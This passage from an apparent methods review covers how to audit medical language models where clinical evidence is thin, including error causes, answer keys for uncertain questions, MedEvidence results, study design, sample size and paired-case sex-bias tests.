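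In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models directly on medical facts. They built the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset, a set of 3,000 true-or-false questions drawn from a large medical database. Accuracy across models from 2024 and earlier ranged from 41% on signs and symptoms to 95% on proteins. They also counted how often the terms in the questions appeared in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found that the categories with low accuracy tended to have rarer terms.

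This is weak support for the rare-text explanation. The comparison covers only the five best and five worst categories, and leaving out the middle can make a relationship look stronger. An accuracy of 41% is also below the 50% expected from guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain it. The models tended to reject true statements, and there may be faults in the questions or the answer key. The researchers made false statements by swapping in a random term and checking that the result was not in their database, but a database can omit true facts, and probably omits more for conditions that few people study.

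PubMed counts are also an imperfect measure of how much text about a topic a model has learned from. Li and colleagues give asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands, as an example of an uncommon phenomenon, but medical textbooks describe it as a classic sign of liver failure.

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, compared individual facts instead of broad categories. For each of 28,375 facts from a clinical database, they counted the PubMed papers that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as a disease and its treatment. About 81% of the facts had fewer than ten such papers. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 23% less accurate in relative terms on those facts than on facts with at least 1,000 papers.

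They then used a technique called knowledge editing to write the facts directly into the model. Accuracy improved, but with the most effective method the model was still 16% less accurate on the rare facts. If a lack of text were the only problem, the gap should have nearly closed. This may be partly because rare facts more often had several correct answers. For example, a disease may have five known complications, and a model that names one will lose the point if the answer key expects another.

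### Biased text

A model can learn a trial's finding correctly and still apply it to patients unlike those in the trial. Suppose a drug relieved symptoms in a trial where 70% of the participants were men. A news story may shorten this to "the drug relieves symptoms", and other websites may copy the story. The training text then contains many copies of the general claim and few descriptions of the people in the trial.

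Training tends to favour general claims because, as Badhe and colleagues explain, a model can often predict text better by giving a common, generic answer than a rare, specific one. In their example, a model may describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant, whoever that person was. The medical equivalent is to give every adult the figure for the average trial participant, even when, as with hair loss on orforglipron, that figure doesn't fit either sex.

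The model can also introduce the overgeneralisation itself. To check, an auditor can give it a paper that clearly describes its participants and ask what the study found. If the paper says "in men aged 40 to 60" and the model writes "in patients", the model has introduced the error, and an instruction to state who took part may fix it. If the paper makes the broad claim, the model has summarised it correctly and the problem is in the literature.

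Retrieval helps only if someone has studied the patient's group. A search can find the separate hair-loss rates for men and women because the label lists them. For psoriasis drugs, a search will mostly return the same trials that underrepresented women. The model may then be able to give a useful warning that the evidence comes mainly from men, but it can't give a reliable figure for women if the trials didn't report one.

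Biased text should cause errors even with famous drugs, where scarce text should not be a problem because so much has been written about them. An auditor who tests only obscure drugs and diseases would therefore miss many errors caused by biased text.

### Outdated text

When medical advice changes, the old advice stays online. Until 2013, the recommended dose of zolpidem for women was 10 mg, and two decades of articles and leaflets had repeated it. A calibrated base model trained on 5,000 pages with the old dose and 1,000 with the new one would give the old dose about five times out of six. Further training may correct this for well-known changes, but developers are less likely to notice an obscure one.

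A model's training text may also contain nothing about the change. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) notes that training text includes outdated information and ends at a fixed cutoff date. Without retrieval, a model has no access to guidance that appeared after that date.

An auditor can check for both problems by sorting questions by when the guidance changed. If the model fails on nearly all changes made after its training cutoff, it lacks the new text. If it also makes many errors on changes from the year or two before the cutoff, and fewer on older changes, its training data probably contains more text with the old guidance than with the new.

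Outdated text is a problem where evidence is thin because a single new study can make a previously correct answer wrong. For example, after orforglipron's pregnancy registry reports useful results, a model may still answer that there are no adequate human data, because websites will have repeated that for years.

An auditor can easily recognise the wrong answers if the answer key includes the former guidance. An answer of 10 mg either repeats the old label or gives the general adult dose without accounting for the patient's sex, while an answer of 7 mg is probably made up.

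### Missing knowledge

Sometimes nobody knows the answer, and the only correct response is to say so. A model can fail here by inventing an answer or by taking one from related evidence, such as the monkey studies of orforglipron.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested whether models invent answers about microbes that don't exist. The researchers made up 200 microbe names, asked 57 models about them, and told the models to reply "NA" if they did not know the species. Models made up an answer in 33.6% of 11,399 replies, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano and 2.5% for GPT-5 to 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

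These errors are therefore avoidable, at least when the question allows the model to say it doesn't know. OpenAI says in its summary of the 2025 paper that some questions have no available answer, but a model can always abstain. Still, the microbe test is easier than most medical questions with thin evidence. A made-up microbe has no literature, while orforglipron has trials, animal studies and a label, and the model has to notice that none of them answers the question about pregnancy. A model that rarely invents facts about made-up microbes also proves little unless it answers correctly about real ones.

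Retrieval can't provide an answer that doesn't exist. If a document describes the gap in the evidence, as the orforglipron label does, retrieval can help the model report that the answer is unknown. Often no document does, and the search returns something related instead. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search fails.

### Telling the causes apart

Asking a model the same question several times can help an auditor distinguish guesses from learned errors. When a model has no stored answer, its guesses tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A model that has learned an outdated dose or an average from the wrong patients will probably repeat the same wrong answer. The safeguard that worked for GPT-5, abstaining when two answers disagree, would therefore miss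 many errors learned from biased or outdated text.

The other useful check is to supply a document and see whether the error disappears. The auditor should choose the document by hand, because a failed search would otherwise look like a failure of the model. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 85% to 96.5% with retrieval, but the search covered the same facts they had used to write the questions, so this is close to the best possible result and ordinary searches may help less. The model must also be able to use the document. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, became less accurate with retrieval because it accepted nearly every statement as true.

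Neither check is conclusive, because a model may make the same guess every time and one wrong answer can have two causes. The predictions are more useful for a whole stratum of questions than for a single error.

| Cause | Wrong answers when the question is repeated | Effect of supplying the best current document | Where errors should be most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare text | Vary | Most errors disappear | Facts that few documents mention, even if the evidence is strong |
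| Biased text | Stay the same and match the figure for better-studied patients | Most errors remain, because the document describes the same patients | Groups that trials left out, even for famous drugs |
| Outdated text | Stay the same and match former guidance | Most errors disappear | Guidance that changed shortly before or after the model's cutoff |
| Missing knowledge | Vary, or repeat a conclusion from related evidence | Most errors remain, unless the document says that the answer is unknown | Questions that no study has addressed |

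## Choosing questions and writing an answer key when the truth is uncertain

An auditor should rate the evidence behind each question before any model answers it. Someone who has already watched a model fail on a question will be quicker to call the evidence thin, and the audit will then find a link between thin evidence and model failure that the auditor's own ratings created. For the same reason, the auditor should write the answer key before seeing any model's answers. If the grading rules have to change after the auditor reads the answers, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) advises keeping the original ratings, regrading every affected answer, and then testing the new rules on ungraded answers.

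### Measuring how thin the evidence is

GRADE certainty ratings come closest to measuring how far a reader can trust an answer. They are easiest to find in the systematic reviews of Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose volunteers pool medical studies and often rate the certainty of each main result. A low rating usually suggests that knowledge is missing. If the reviewers lowered it for indirectness, that suggests the studies covered the wrong patients, and so that errors would come from biased text. But reviewers have never rated the evidence on many of the questions an auditor will want to ask.

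Other organisations grade evidence on their own scales, which are easy to mistranslate. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) put 20,611 medical claims from three grading systems onto one four-level scale. One system was that of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care and gives a D to services it recommends against. Tayebi Arasteh counted a D as very low certainty, the same as the task force's grade for insufficient evidence. But the task force gives a D only when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Only 19 claims in the collection had a D, so the error hardly matters there, but in a small audit of screening questions it would put some of the best-supported answers in the stratum with thin evidence.

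The number of trials and participants is easy to look up, and a zero shows that nobody has studied the question. But the number is a poor guide to quality, since a dozen small, badly run trials can teach us less than one good one. Auditors should count trials rather than papers, because one trial often produces several papers. Models can make this mistake too. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they gave too much credit to several reports of the same trial.

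The share of participants who resemble the patient is the best guide to errors from biased text. The auditor should also record how many such participants there are.

PubMed counts, frequency in training text and disease prevalence estimate how much text a model had to learn from, not how thin the human evidence is. Prevalence is the crudest of these measures because it would group well-studied rare diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, with those that have only a handful of case reports.

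The auditor should count papers on the particular question, not the whole field. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-5 roughly 8,500 questions based on Cochrane reviews without showing it the reviews. It got 59.1% right for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% right for the most-cited. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with the number of reviews in a field (−0.14). Citations may not be the cause, however. GPT-5 did worst on questions that the review found too little evidence to answer, and such reviews probably attract fewer citations.

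Searching a model's training text is the most direct way to measure how often something appears in it, but few developers publish that text. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched Dolma, the open collection of text behind the model OLMo 2, for the title of every Cochrane review in their test. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, probably because other websites had had longer to mention them. Such counts should be a rough guide to closed models too, since facts that are rare in one training dataset are usually rare in others. However, counting titles misses web pages that repeat a review's finding without naming the review.

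No measure on this list detects outdated text. For that, the auditor has to record when the accepted answer last changed.

### Four questions on which the measures disagree

The descriptions of the text below are rough judgements and not counts.

| Question | Evidence | Participants like the patient | Text to learn from | Condition | Likeliest cause of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene is faulty in Barth syndrome? | Strong, but from genetics and not trials | Not relevant | Little | Very rare | Rare text |
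| Does an osteoporosis drug that prevents fractures in women also prevent them in men? | Strong for women, weaker for men | None, if the trials enrolled only women | A lot, mostly about women | Common | Biased text |
| What dose of standard zolpidem should a woman start on? | The current US label gives 5 mg | Enough to show that women clear the drug more slowly | A lot, much of it from before 2013 | Common | Outdated text |
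| Does orforglipron in early pregnancy cause birth defects? | No adequate human studies | 14 reported pregnancies in the main trials | A lot about the drug, little about pregnancy | Common | Missing knowledge |

An auditor who sorted these questions by prevalence would classify only the Barth syndrome question as having thin evidence, although it has the firmest answer of the four. Orforglipron would look well studied to an auditor who counted trial participants, because thousands of people took it, or who searched PubMed for the drug's name without adding "pregnancy". An auditor using GRADE would rate the evidence on osteoporosis in men too highly if they copied the rating from a review of trials in women without lowering it.

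Most audits mainly need two ratings for each question: how certain the evidence is for this patient, and how much has been written on the question. The two tend to rise together, so a random sample will contain few questions with one rating high and the other low, and the auditor has to look for them. If a model fails mainly on firm answers that few people have written down, such as the gene that causes Barth syndrome, it had too little text to learn from. If it fails mainly on popular topics with weak studies, it is probably repeating claims that the studies don't support.

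### Writing a key when nobody knows the answer

A key can grade a model against what researchers know now, against the opinions of several experts, or against what researchers find out later.

For most questions that nobody can answer, it makes sense to grade against current knowledge and count "unknown" as the correct reply. But the key needs to distinguish between questions researchers have never studied, questions they have studied without reaching a conclusion, and questions where they have found that two treatments work about equally well. The last is a finding that a patient could reasonably act on.

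People and models both confuse "refuted" with "not enough information" when they write answer keys. Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini draft the key for 16,501 questions based on Cochrane reviews, and two annotators judged 92% of a sample of 100 answers to be correct. This confusion was a common mistake. Wang and Chen used GPT-4o in the same way, and 86 of the 100 items they checked fully matched the review. If such mistakes cluster on questions with thin evidence, even a perfect model will seem less accurate there, so a person should check every answer to those questions.

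Expert panels are better for questions that call for judgement, such as how much a new symptom should raise a doctor's suspicion of a rare disease. Medical schools use the *script concordance test* for such questions, which gives each answer credit according to how many experts on a panel chose it. Suppose six of ten experts think the symptom makes the disease more likely, three think it changes nothing and one thinks it makes the disease less likely. Dividing each count by the largest gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Jiang and colleagues draw on this test for the part of their rubric that covers uncertainty, though nobody has yet checked whether different graders using the rubric reach the same scores.

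Recording experts' disagreement is more honest than forcing a majority vote, but it doesn't protect against a false belief that most experts share. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned. An expert panel would probably have endorsed most of them a year before the trial. An auditor shouldn't use a panel to settle a fact they can look up.

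The remaining method is to find questions that were open when a model's training ended and that a study has since settled. Checking the model's predictions against the results is a good test of calibration, as long as the model has no access to search. Each question needs two answer keys, one for what was known when training ended and one for the later result. Under the first key, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that confidently guessed the eventual result was lucky. The method favours topics that attract large trials, so it will supply few questions about medicines in pregnancy.

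Answers change often enough to supply test questions. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the answer had changed for 512 of them, about a third. Most often it changed from "not enough information" to a definite answer. They asked eight models these 512 questions, and the models gave the outdated answer between 32% and 41% of the time.

The researchers think the models gave outdated answers because they remembered old studies, but there were only three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would have given the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that often chose "not enough information" would have seemed even more outdated, because that was the old answer to 46% of the questions and the new answer to only 31%. Their stronger evidence is that the models' explanations often cited reviews many years old.

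Each question and each answer needs a date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models what earlier versions of guidelines had recommended, and they were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on the current versions. A model may therefore remember an old recommendation without knowing what year it comes from. Auditors can reuse the 1,709 verified guideline changes in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), which tests each model with no documents, with only the old guideline, and with the full evidence.

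### An answer that moved: hormone therapy for menopause

For two decades, US labels for menopausal hormone therapy had a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that covered cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. The warning followed the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial whose participants were 63 years old on average, older than most women who start treatment for hot flushes.

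On 10 November 2025, the FDA announced that it was removing the boxed warning from menopause hormone therapy. According to RAPS, the FDA recommended dropping the dementia warning from the label altogether but keeping the warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer outside the box. Axios' *FDA scraps "black box" warning from menopause hormone therapy* (2025) overstated the change by reporting that references to all three risks would come off the labels. The boxed warning about endometrial cancer stays on systemic products that contain only oestrogen. The FDA also recommended that labels drop the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, and suggest that women start systemic treatment before the age of 60 or within ten years of menopause.

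The labels did not change in November, because companies first had to submit new wording. By February 2026, 29 had done so, and the FDA approved the first six revised labels that month.

Suppose the test question is whether the label of a particular hormone product has a boxed warning about breast cancer. The correct answer was yes in October 2025 and still yes in December, although news reports suggested otherwise. By March 2026 it depended on the product. If the question is instead whether the label warns about breast cancer anywhere, the answer may be yes on all three dates. An answer key based on the news reports would mark some correct answers wrong.

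The evidence on menopausal hormone therapy changed less than the labels did. The FDA relied on a review of existing research that included a reanalysis of data on younger women, according to epocrates' *Six menopausal hormone therapies receive first round of FDA‑approved label updates* (2026). The auditor should therefore write one key for what the label contains and another for what the studies found. The key about the studies has to specify the woman's age, because the randomised studies cited in the FDA's announcement found fewer fractures and lower mortality in women who started within ten years of menopause. Little can be inferred from those results about a woman who starts at 70. The FDA is also defending its own decision in the announcement, so the auditor should check its claims against an independent review.

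### MedEvidence

The MedEvidence test is unusually useful here because it records the certainty of the evidence behind its questions. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built it from 100 Cochrane reviews. Three annotators turned the reviews' conclusions into 284 questions about whether an outcome with one treatment was higher than, lower than or the same as with another. They also collected the 329 articles behind the conclusions and noted the GRADE rating where the reviewers had given one.

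The five possible answers included three definite findings, "higher", "lower" and "no difference". "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers analysed the studies but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" meant that no study provided enough data to analyse. The annotators counted "may reduce" as "lower", but if the reviewers reported a difference and were very uncertain about it, the annotators discarded the question as ambiguous. This made the answer key clearer, but it also removed some of the questions that would be most useful for testing a model where the evidence is thin.

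The researchers gave 24 models the studies but not the review, and asked each for a rationale and one of the five answers. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%, a gap well within the margin of error. The scores appear to cover only 250 of the 284 questions, because 62.4% is exactly 156 out of 250 and no whole number out of 284 gives that figure.

In a later version, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) added a 25th model, which did not beat DeepSeek V3, and compared the models with three clinicians. The clinicians answered 20 questions each from the same material, spending about ten minutes on each question, and got 72% right on average. With only 60 answers, the true figure could plausibly be from about 60% to 83%, so the comparison doesn't show that clinicians are better than the best models.

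Some low scores reflected how models wrote their answers rather than their medical judgment. Any reply that did not exactly match one of the five answers counted as wrong, and eight models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time. DeepSeek V3 correctly concluded that cleaning the umbilical cord with chlorhexidine lowers newborn deaths, but its answer was marked wrong because it put "Lower" in bold. An auditor should count such failures separately from wrong medical conclusions.

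The models' accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. They also did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Since the models were given the studies, scarce training text cannot explain the pattern.

One question concerned a trial that compared two ways of monitoring how well 87 infants digested their feeds. Two infants in one group developed necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, and none did in the other. The reviewers considered the effect uncertain, because two cases are too few to show whether the choice of monitoring method made a difference. Of the 24 models, only DeepSeek V3 answered that the effect was uncertain.

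Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. They conclude that models, unlike human experts, struggle to judge the quality of evidence and to remain sceptical.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, the researchers showed DeepSeek V3 that study alone and checked whether its answer matched the review's. For a question with only one study, "no agreement" therefore means that DeepSeek V3 had already answered it wrongly from the same material, so part of the gap between 92% and 41% only shows that the model is consistent with itself. Two clinicians later made the same judgement for 50 questions each and agreed with DeepSeek V3 74% of the time, but guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

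### Weak evidence or reluctance to answer "uncertain"

The trend with GRADE certainty could arise because models avoid the answer "uncertain". Polzak and colleagues point out that reviewers mostly conclude that an effect is uncertain when the evidence is weak. Models that avoid this answer will therefore make more errors there, even if weak evidence doesn't otherwise affect them.

A model might correctly answer 70% of questions that have a definite answer, at every level of certainty, but only 20% of questions where the correct answer is "uncertain".

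| GRADE level | Questions where "uncertain" is correct (invented) | The model's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0% | 70% |
| Moderate | 10% | 65% |
| Low | 20% | 60% |
| Very low | 70% | 35% |

Accuracy falls by half from the top row to the bottom, although the model handles definite findings equally well in every row. This effect alone could explain why accuracy rises with certainty in MedEvidence. The trend remained when Polzak and colleagues told the models to consider each study's design and level of evidence, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the models may still have avoided answering "uncertain".

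The same doubt applies to an experiment by Wang and Chen, who tested GPT-4o-mini on recommendations from the American Heart Association. The model made 101 errors on recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion and only three on those with the strongest evidence. But nearly all its errors concerned weak recommendations, which the guideline makes only tentatively. These are also counts, not rates, so they partly reflect how many recommendations are in each group.

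The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to drop every question whose answer is "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" and see whether accuracy still rises with certainty. Some questions with weak evidence would remain, because annotators kept conclusions like "may reduce" as definite answers. If the trend disappears, the models' problem is recognising inconclusive evidence, but if it remains, they also misread definite findings from weak studies. Polzak and colleagues did not publish this comparison, but an auditor could run it because their questions and ratings are public.

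In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) kept only the 203 MedEvidence questions with a definite answer, but still let models choose "uncertain". The correct answer to the other 81 questions is "uncertain", so a model too reluctant ever to choose it could score at most about 71% on the full set.

In their own experiment, they replaced the real treatments in the studies with invented words, unrelated drugs, household objects such as bowling balls, and poisons such as mustard gas. The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly still gave definite answers. Even when instructed to be sceptical, no model chose "uncertain" much more often than it had for the real treatments, and the average rise was less than 13 percentage points. The tendency to avoid "uncertain" therefore persisted in models newer than those in MedEvidence, at least when they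 had studies to read. They chose it more often without the studies.

When GPT-5 had no studies to read in Wang and Chen's study, it recognised only 37% of the 1,054 questions for which the correct answer was "no evidence", and only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. It therefore gave that answer about 1,300 times, more often than it appears in the answer key. Wang and Chen conclude that GPT-5 expresses uncertainty too rarely, but these results suggest that it usually does so on the wrong questions, so telling such a model to hedge more would not help.

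These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. A single list of five answers combines two skills in one score: judging which way the best available estimate points and judging how certain the evidence is. An auditor testing a current model can avoid much of the ambiguity by asking about each separately. A model that reads the studies correctly but overstates their strength will then get the first question right and the second wrong.

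It also helps to include questions about false claims that once seemed well supported and true claims with weak support. Tayebi Arasteh, who found that models could not state evidence grades better than chance, used the overturned medical practices as the false claims. True claims with weak support were much harder to find. The collection had only seven, all services that the Preventive Services Task Force had graded C. The task force gives a C when it is at least moderately certain that the benefit is small, so the evidence for even those seven was not really weak. Cochrane conclusions that started at low certainty and that larger trials later confirmed would be a better source.

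## Comparing populations fairly: controls, paired cases and sample size

Two benchmarks test models on women's health, but without a comparison group, neither one's scores can show that a model performs worse where evidence is thin.

Adding a score for men's health isn't enough, because the women's and men's questions may differ in how often the evidence is thin. Suppose a model gets 12% of questions wrong where the evidence is strong and 18% wrong where it is thin, whatever the patient's sex. If 80% of the women's questions have thin evidence but only 20% of the men's do, the model will get 16.8% of the women's questions wrong and 13.2% of the men's, entirely because of the mix of questions.

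### The two-by-two design

Auditors can avoid this problem by sorting questions into four cells, based on whether the evidence is strong or thin and whether the question is about the population of interest or a comparison population. In this invented example, each cell has 200 questions.

| | Error rate, strong evidence | Error rate, thin evidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison population (men) | 12% (24 errors) | 18% (36 errors) | 6 points |
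| Women | 14% (28 errors) | 26% (52 errors) | 12 points |

The extra degradation in women is 12 minus 6, or 6 points. An auditor who looked only at questions with thin evidence would see an 8-point gap between the sexes, but 2 of those points also appear when the evidence is strong.

The uncertainty in all four error rates contributes to the uncertainty in the extra degradation. Its standard error is the square root of (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.26 × 0.74)/200, which is 5.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, in each direction, from −4 to +16. This range includes zero, so the audit's results are consistent with no extra degradation.

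The audit can't distinguish the rise among women from the rise among men. The rise is 12 points among women, give or take 8, and 6 points among men, give or take 7. Only the rise among women is clearly above zero, but that doesn't show that thin evidence causes errors for women and not for men.

The auditor should decide in advance whether to compare increases in error rates in percentage points or as ratios, because the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. If the error rate rose from 5% to 10% in men and from 15% to 25% in women, the increase in women would be larger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. Percentage points are usually more useful to a hospital because they are the number of extra wrong answers per 100 questions.

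### Matching the cells

The four cells should have the same mix of question types, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but only about a fifth of questions with five options. They should also have the same share of questions whose correct answer is "unknown", because the models in MedEvidence did worst when the effect was uncertain.

An auditor can match difficulty by having doctors answer the questions with the relevant documents in front of them, and then choosing questions so that the doctors' accuracy is similar in every group being compared. Another model's error rate is a bad measure of difficulty because facts that are rare in one model's training text are usually rare in others'. Matching on it would remove many of the questions on which thin evidence causes failures.

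Each cell also needs many diseases. In Zaaijer and Groen's study, the osteoporosis trials enrolled only women and the psoriasis trials mostly men. If an audit used only these two diseases, its strong-evidence cells would contain osteoporosis in women and psoriasis in men, and its thin-evidence cells would contain the reverse. If the psoriasis questions were harder and added 5 points to everyone's error rate, moving from strong to thin evidence would raise errors by 5 points in women and lower them by 5 points in men. The audit would then report 10 points of extra degradation for women that came from the difficulty of the questions, not from the evidence.

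The comparison population depends on what the auditor wants to know. For medicines in pregnancy, it could be non-pregnant adults who take the same drugs. For rare diseases, it could be common diseases that the same specialists treat.

### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. A standard approximation, of the kind that the software library *evalci* (2026) uses, gives the number of questions needed in each group:

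n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each group needs 7.85 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 questions. With only 200 per group, the audit would miss the difference about two times in three.

| Difference the auditor wants to detect | Questions needed for 80% power |
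|---|---|
| 10% against 20% | About 200 in each of two groups |
| 10% against 15% | About 680 in each of two groups |
| 14% against 26%, the rise among women in the example | About 170 in each of two cells |
| 6 points of extra degradation, as in the example | About 1,230 in each of four cells |

The last row comes to more than 4,900 questions. Few auditors will be able to write that many, and for some rare diseases that many distinct questions may not exist. With 200 questions per cell, an audit reaches an 80% chance of detecting extra degradation only if the degradation is at least about 15 points.

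A smaller audit of 800 questions is still enough to show whether a model gets worse for women where the evidence is thin, which may be all a hospital needs to know before deciding how to use the model. But the auditor should publish the interval for how much more the model degrades for women than for men, and not write "no difference between the sexes", because a true difference of 15 points would also fit the results.

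### What paired cases isolate

Paired cases avoid the problem of matching because each case is its own control. If a model's answers to the two versions of a case differ more than its answers to the same text given twice, the changed attribute is the cause.

A paired test measures whether a model's answer changes with a patient attribute, not whether the answer is correct. A model that recommends 10 mg of standard zolpidem to both a man and a woman passes, even though the woman's dose is twice what the US label recommends. A model with no information about a disease also passes if it gives both patients the same invented treatment.

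In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Flash more often gave the less urgent rating to the woman in a pair. When told to reason step by step, the model no longer showed this difference, but only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its agreement with the hospital's ratings fell to almost nothing.

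Pairing also gives a more precise estimate from a small sample, because it removes differences in difficulty between cases. Suppose a model answers 500 pairs and gets 70 of the women's versions wrong and 50 of the men's, a gap of 4 points. Treating the versions as two separate groups gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 8 points for the gap. If the model gets both versions wrong in 30 pairs, then it gets only the woman's version wrong in 40 pairs and only the man's in 20, and the paired calculation narrows the interval to between 1 and 7 points.

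### Which differences come from the patient's attributes

Researchers have used the method on language models for several years. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early study, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, though GPT-4 is now long out of date.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds but identical clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Patients labelled high-income were more likely to be offered CT or MRI scans.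 *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

A sixfold difference is too large for random variation to explain. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because a model's answer may change after any edit. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message*. They removed the messages where sex mattered medically from a set of 275 patient messages, leaving 208. They made nine changes that should not affect the advice. Some changed the patient's gender or tone, and others only added typos or extra spaces. They also gave four models the unedited messages again, and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed without any edit.

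| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed |
|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 points | 5.4 points |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Typos added | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Extra spaces added | 6.4 points | 0.9 points |
| All capitals | 5.4 points | 2.1 points |

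Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as adding typos did. An auditor who tested only the gender swap would have found an effect of nearly 8 points on home care and might have called it gender bias, even though most of it could come from a general sensitivity to edits. A paired audit should therefore include a meaningless edit, such as added typos, as a control.

The study also reports that, after the researchers added extra spaces to the messages, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. This is weaker evidence of a sex difference than a gender swap would be, because the women and men sent different messages about different illnesses.

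Young and Matthews' results show how much random variation matters. They built 9,346 pairs from real emergency department records, changing only the patient's name and sex, and decided in advance that chance alone might change up to 5% of ratings. All five models changed more than 5%. But in another condition, they removed the name, age and sex from both versions, which should have left two identical texts.

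| Model | Rating changed when name and sex were swapped | Rating changed when both versions had no name, age or sex | Pairs where the woman was rated less urgent, for each pair where the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

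Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, but the rate of changed ratings doesn't support that for the last three models in the table, because it was no higher than the rate for texts that should have been identical. Removing the age may have made some cases more ambiguous and so raised the rate for those texts, but the 5% limit was clearly too low for these models. The only direct repeat test used Gemini, whose rating changed in 2 of 499 cases.

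The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. Random variation should favour neither sex, but DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating more than twice as often as the man. The ratio returned to 1.00 when the name, age and sex were removed. Subtracting the changes in the other direction leaves about 4% of all pairs, which is much smaller than 12% but more clearly a bias against women.

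Differences between free-text answers also need to be compared with the differences that chance alone produces. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases where the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis, and asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses. At a medium randomness setting, the lists for the male and female versions of a case differed by at least one diagnosis in 58–78% of pairs. The researchers asked each question ten times and combined the answers, which reduces the noise, but they did not report how often two lists for the same sex would differ. The lists differed more at higher randomness settings, so some of the difference is probably noise. Splitting the ten answers about each woman into two groups of five and comparing the groups would have shown how much.

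Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had models summarise a male and a female version of each of 617 English care records. Google's Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, although the male and female records contained them equally often. It described one man as having a "complex medical history", while its summary for the matching woman began with her living alone in a town house. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that one model can pass a test that another of the same generation fails.

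### When a woman should get a different answer

A model is sometimes wrong to give both sexes the same answer. For example, it would be wrong to tell a man and a woman to expect the same rate of hair loss on orforglipron. Similarly, a nurse could be right to see a young woman with sudden lower abdominal pain before a man with the same symptoms, because she may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her.

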